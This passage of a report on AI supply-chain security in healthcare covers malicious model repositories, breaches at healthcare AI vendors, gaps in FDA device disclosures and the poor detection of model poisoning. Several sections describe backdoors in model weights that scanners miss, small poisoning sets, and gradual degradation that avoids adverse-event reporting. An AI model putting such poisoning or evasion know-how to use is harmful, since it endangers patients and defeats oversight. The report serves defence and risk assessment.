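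A supplier can prevent this kind of mistake by allowing downloads only from named accounts that somebody has checked, rather than relying on popularity. The problem goes well beyond these cases. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) counts hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and on ClawHub, a site for sharing add-ons for AI agents.

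These attackers used models as bait or packaging for malware that targeted the computer. Scanners can look for such malware because it has to contain code that does something suspicious, but a backdoor in a model's weights contains no such code.

### Breaches at healthcare AI suppliers

In September 2025 Healthcare Interactive, which sells AI-based software for enrolling people in health insurance and billing them, confirmed that hackers had copied its customers' data. The stolen records included social security numbers, insurance details and information about patients' care, according to *AI-driven medical benefits servicer hit with data breach* (Dissent, 2025). Cognetryx's *When a Healthcare AI Vendor Gets Breached, Whose Problem Is It?* puts the number of people affected at more than three million. However the hackers got in, deleting records the company no longer needed would have reduced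 the damage.

Xsolis sells software that uses AI to help hospitals and insurers decide whether a patient qualifies for hospital care. On 20 January 2026, a phishing attack let an intruder into its network, and the company noticed two days later (HealthExec, *Healthcare AI vendor suffers data breach, exposing patient records to hackers*). The breach affected 1.4 million people. Xsolis works with more than 600 hospitals and insurers and connects directly to electronic health record systems (Paubox, *Xsolis announces breach impacting 1.4 million*, 2026). If the intruder used a stolen password, giving each employee a hardware security key would probably have stopped the attack, because these keys don't work on fake login pages. Either way, restricting what one employee's account could reach would have limited the damage.

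The attacks on these two AI vendors would have worked just as well against a billing firm that had no AI, so a general security certificate is relevant evidence here.

An AI product can also cause a privacy breach without being attacked. In December 2024 an Ontario hospital told the province's privacy commissioner that an AI note-taking tool had joined and recorded an online meeting about liver patients. The tool belonged to a doctor who no longer worked at the hospital (McCarthy Tétrault's *AI scribes and privacy risks*). The supplier could have prevented this by having the tool ask the host for permission before each meeting, and the hospital could have prevented it by removing the doctor from the invitation.

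Breaches of patient data are prominent in the public record partly because US law requires companies to report them. Health privacy law does not apply to photographs of vials, the structures of unpatented molecules or a model's weights. If a supplier lost any of these, it might tell only the affected customer. The public record is therefore a poor guide to how often suppliers to drug companies lose data.

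### What public documents disclose about AI devices

The FDA had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency publishes a summary of the evidence for most of them, and several research groups have tallied what these summaries contain.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 691 devices cleared by July 2023. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examines all 168 devices authorised in 2024. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) screens 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled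 Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) examines summaries published by April 2025 for security risk assessments. AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology* reports on a study of 24 devices.

| What the researchers looked for | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Information on training data | 10 of 24 Alzheimer's devices (41.7%) | AuntMinnie |
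| Sample size | 323 of 691 devices (46.7%) | Lin and colleagues |
| Traceability, such as the origin of data and models or audit logs | 43 of 1,105 summaries (3.9%) | Salih and colleagues |
| Any mention of cybersecurity | 91 of 168 devices (54.2%) | Almarie and colleagues |
| Security risk assessment | Missing or inadequate for over 65% of devices | Mitra and colleagues |
| Predetermined change control plan | 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) | Almarie and colleagues |

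Some of these figures need careful interpretation. Lin and colleagues refer to the size of the training sample in their abstract, but in their results they mention only "sample sizes" and count participants, so the figure probably concerns the studies that tested the devices. Salih and colleagues report 8.3% for traceability because they left out 586 summaries in which they had found no relevant evidence, whereas the table counts every summary they screened. Mitra and colleagues combine missing assessments with ones they consider inadequate, and they have developed their own assessment method, so other experts might arrive at a lower number.

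A summary that omits cybersecurity also doesn't prove that the manufacturer neglected it. Most of the connected devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 fell under section 524B, so their manufacturers had to submit a security plan. Yet almost half of that year's summaries did not mention cybersecurity. Some of those devices may not have been connected to anything, but for others there is probably a security file that the public cannot read. A hospital should ask the manufacturer for the file rather than judge from the summary. The low share of update plans doesn't indicate poor security either, since a manufacturer without one has to ask the FDA before it significantly changes the model.

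Reading too much into a positive result is also a mistake. Salih and colleagues found evidence of robustness in 299 summaries, more than for any other quality they assessed. Most of it concerned whether repeated measurements with a device give the same result, so a manufacturer could score well without testing any adversarial inputs.

Openness has not clearly improved over time. Salih and colleagues counted a summary as transparent if it gave evidence on at least three of six qualities, including fairness, traceability and robustness, and found that later summaries were no more likely to meet that standard than earlier ones. Lin and colleagues found that manufacturers reported safety assessment results for 36.8% of devices cleared before 2021 but only 13.4% of later ones, although the later summaries more often included a bias assessment.

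Suppliers outside medical-device regulation choose what to publish. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* scored the public information on commercial veterinary AI, which needs no FDA clearance before sale in the United States. On a scale weighted by clinical risk, image-analysis tools averaged 13.1%, while generative tools and tools that listen to consultations averaged 1.8%. Only 2.1% of suppliers in the second group cited peer-reviewed evidence, compared with 36.8% of image-analysis suppliers. The supplier of a vial model is in a similar position, because no regulator publishes a summary of its product.

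### Why adverse-event reports would miss an attack

Once a device is in use, US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. Lin and colleagues found 489 such reports on 36 of the 691 devices they studied. The reports covered 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

A poisoned dosing model would be hard to recognise in this database. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* that the most common problem among 1,841 reports on AI devices was an incorrect or imprecise result, which an attack or an ordinary fault could cause. Manufacturers also choose the problem codes themselves, often badly. Li and colleagues had a language model recode the reports, and people who judged a sample of its disagreements with the manufacturers preferred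 the model's problem code 74% of the time, excluding ties.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* analysed devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found many missing or misleading entries, and no reporting on risks from a model's training data. *AEGIS* points out that manufacturers also do not have to report a gradual loss of accuracy. An attacker who made a model slightly worse each month might therefore never cause a reportable event.

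### How customers vet their suppliers

The Health Sector Coordinating Council bases its account of how hospitals check the AI they buy on its members' experience rather than a survey, so it gives no sample size, response rate or question wording. Its guide says many hospitals have incomplete or outdated lists of their suppliers, which would make it hard for them to work out whom to ask about an incident like LiteLLM's. The guide is even weaker evidence about drug makers, whose quality departments already have to assess suppliers.

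Anyone who uses a survey on this subject should check who paid for it and what it asked. Companies that sell risk assessments benefit from survey results that make customers look unprepared. The wording of questions matters too, because a hospital that sends every supplier the same questions about passwords and backups could truthfully answer yes to "Do you assess the security of your AI suppliers?" It would be more informative to ask whether the hospital had seen the results of an attack test before its last purchase.

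### Low risk or poor detection?

Outside the laboratory, attackers have mostly stolen passwords and personal data, although 47 marked X-rays or 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in experiments.

One explanation for the small number of known attacks on models is that they don't pay. A thief can use a stolen password or cryptocurrency wallet within hours. Someone who poisons the vial model has to understand the supplier's pipeline, wait for the next release and then get a marked vial onto the filling line, and has nothing to sell at the end. The malware in the Hugging Face case fits this, since it collected passwords and wallets and left models alone. The small number probably does reflect a low risk from criminals who want quick money.

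This reasoning doesn't cover people with other motives, such as a dismissed labeller or a competitor who wants to know which molecules a company has tested. Such attackers are also much less likely to be caught. Users discovered the LiteLLM malware quickly because it crashed computers and thousands of developers had installed it. A backdoored vial model doesn't crash computers, passes its acceptance test and may run at only one plant. Leakage is even harder to notice if the attacker has its own copy of a shared model.

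The absence of known cases proves little when detection is poor. Suppose that 60 AI products on the market contained poisoned models, and that each had a 5% chance of becoming publicly known. The chance that all 60 stayed secret would be 0.95^60, or about 5%. If each had only a 1% chance, 300 poisoned products would be about as likely to all stay secret (0.99^300 ≈ 5%). Nobody has measured the real chance of detection, so the record cannot show whether the true number is zero or several hundred.

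The incidents weaken the argument that risk is low because outsiders cannot reach a closed dataset. The malicious LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning releases ran on developers' computers and stole the kind of credentials that can open a company's cloud storage. If such credentials allowed changes to the vial images, an outsider could have used them to poison the dataset.

A supplier that installed one of these releases can check whether this happened by comparing its training images with a snapshot from before the installation. It should tell its customers the result even if it finds nothing, because a clean search result is better evidence than the absence of reports.
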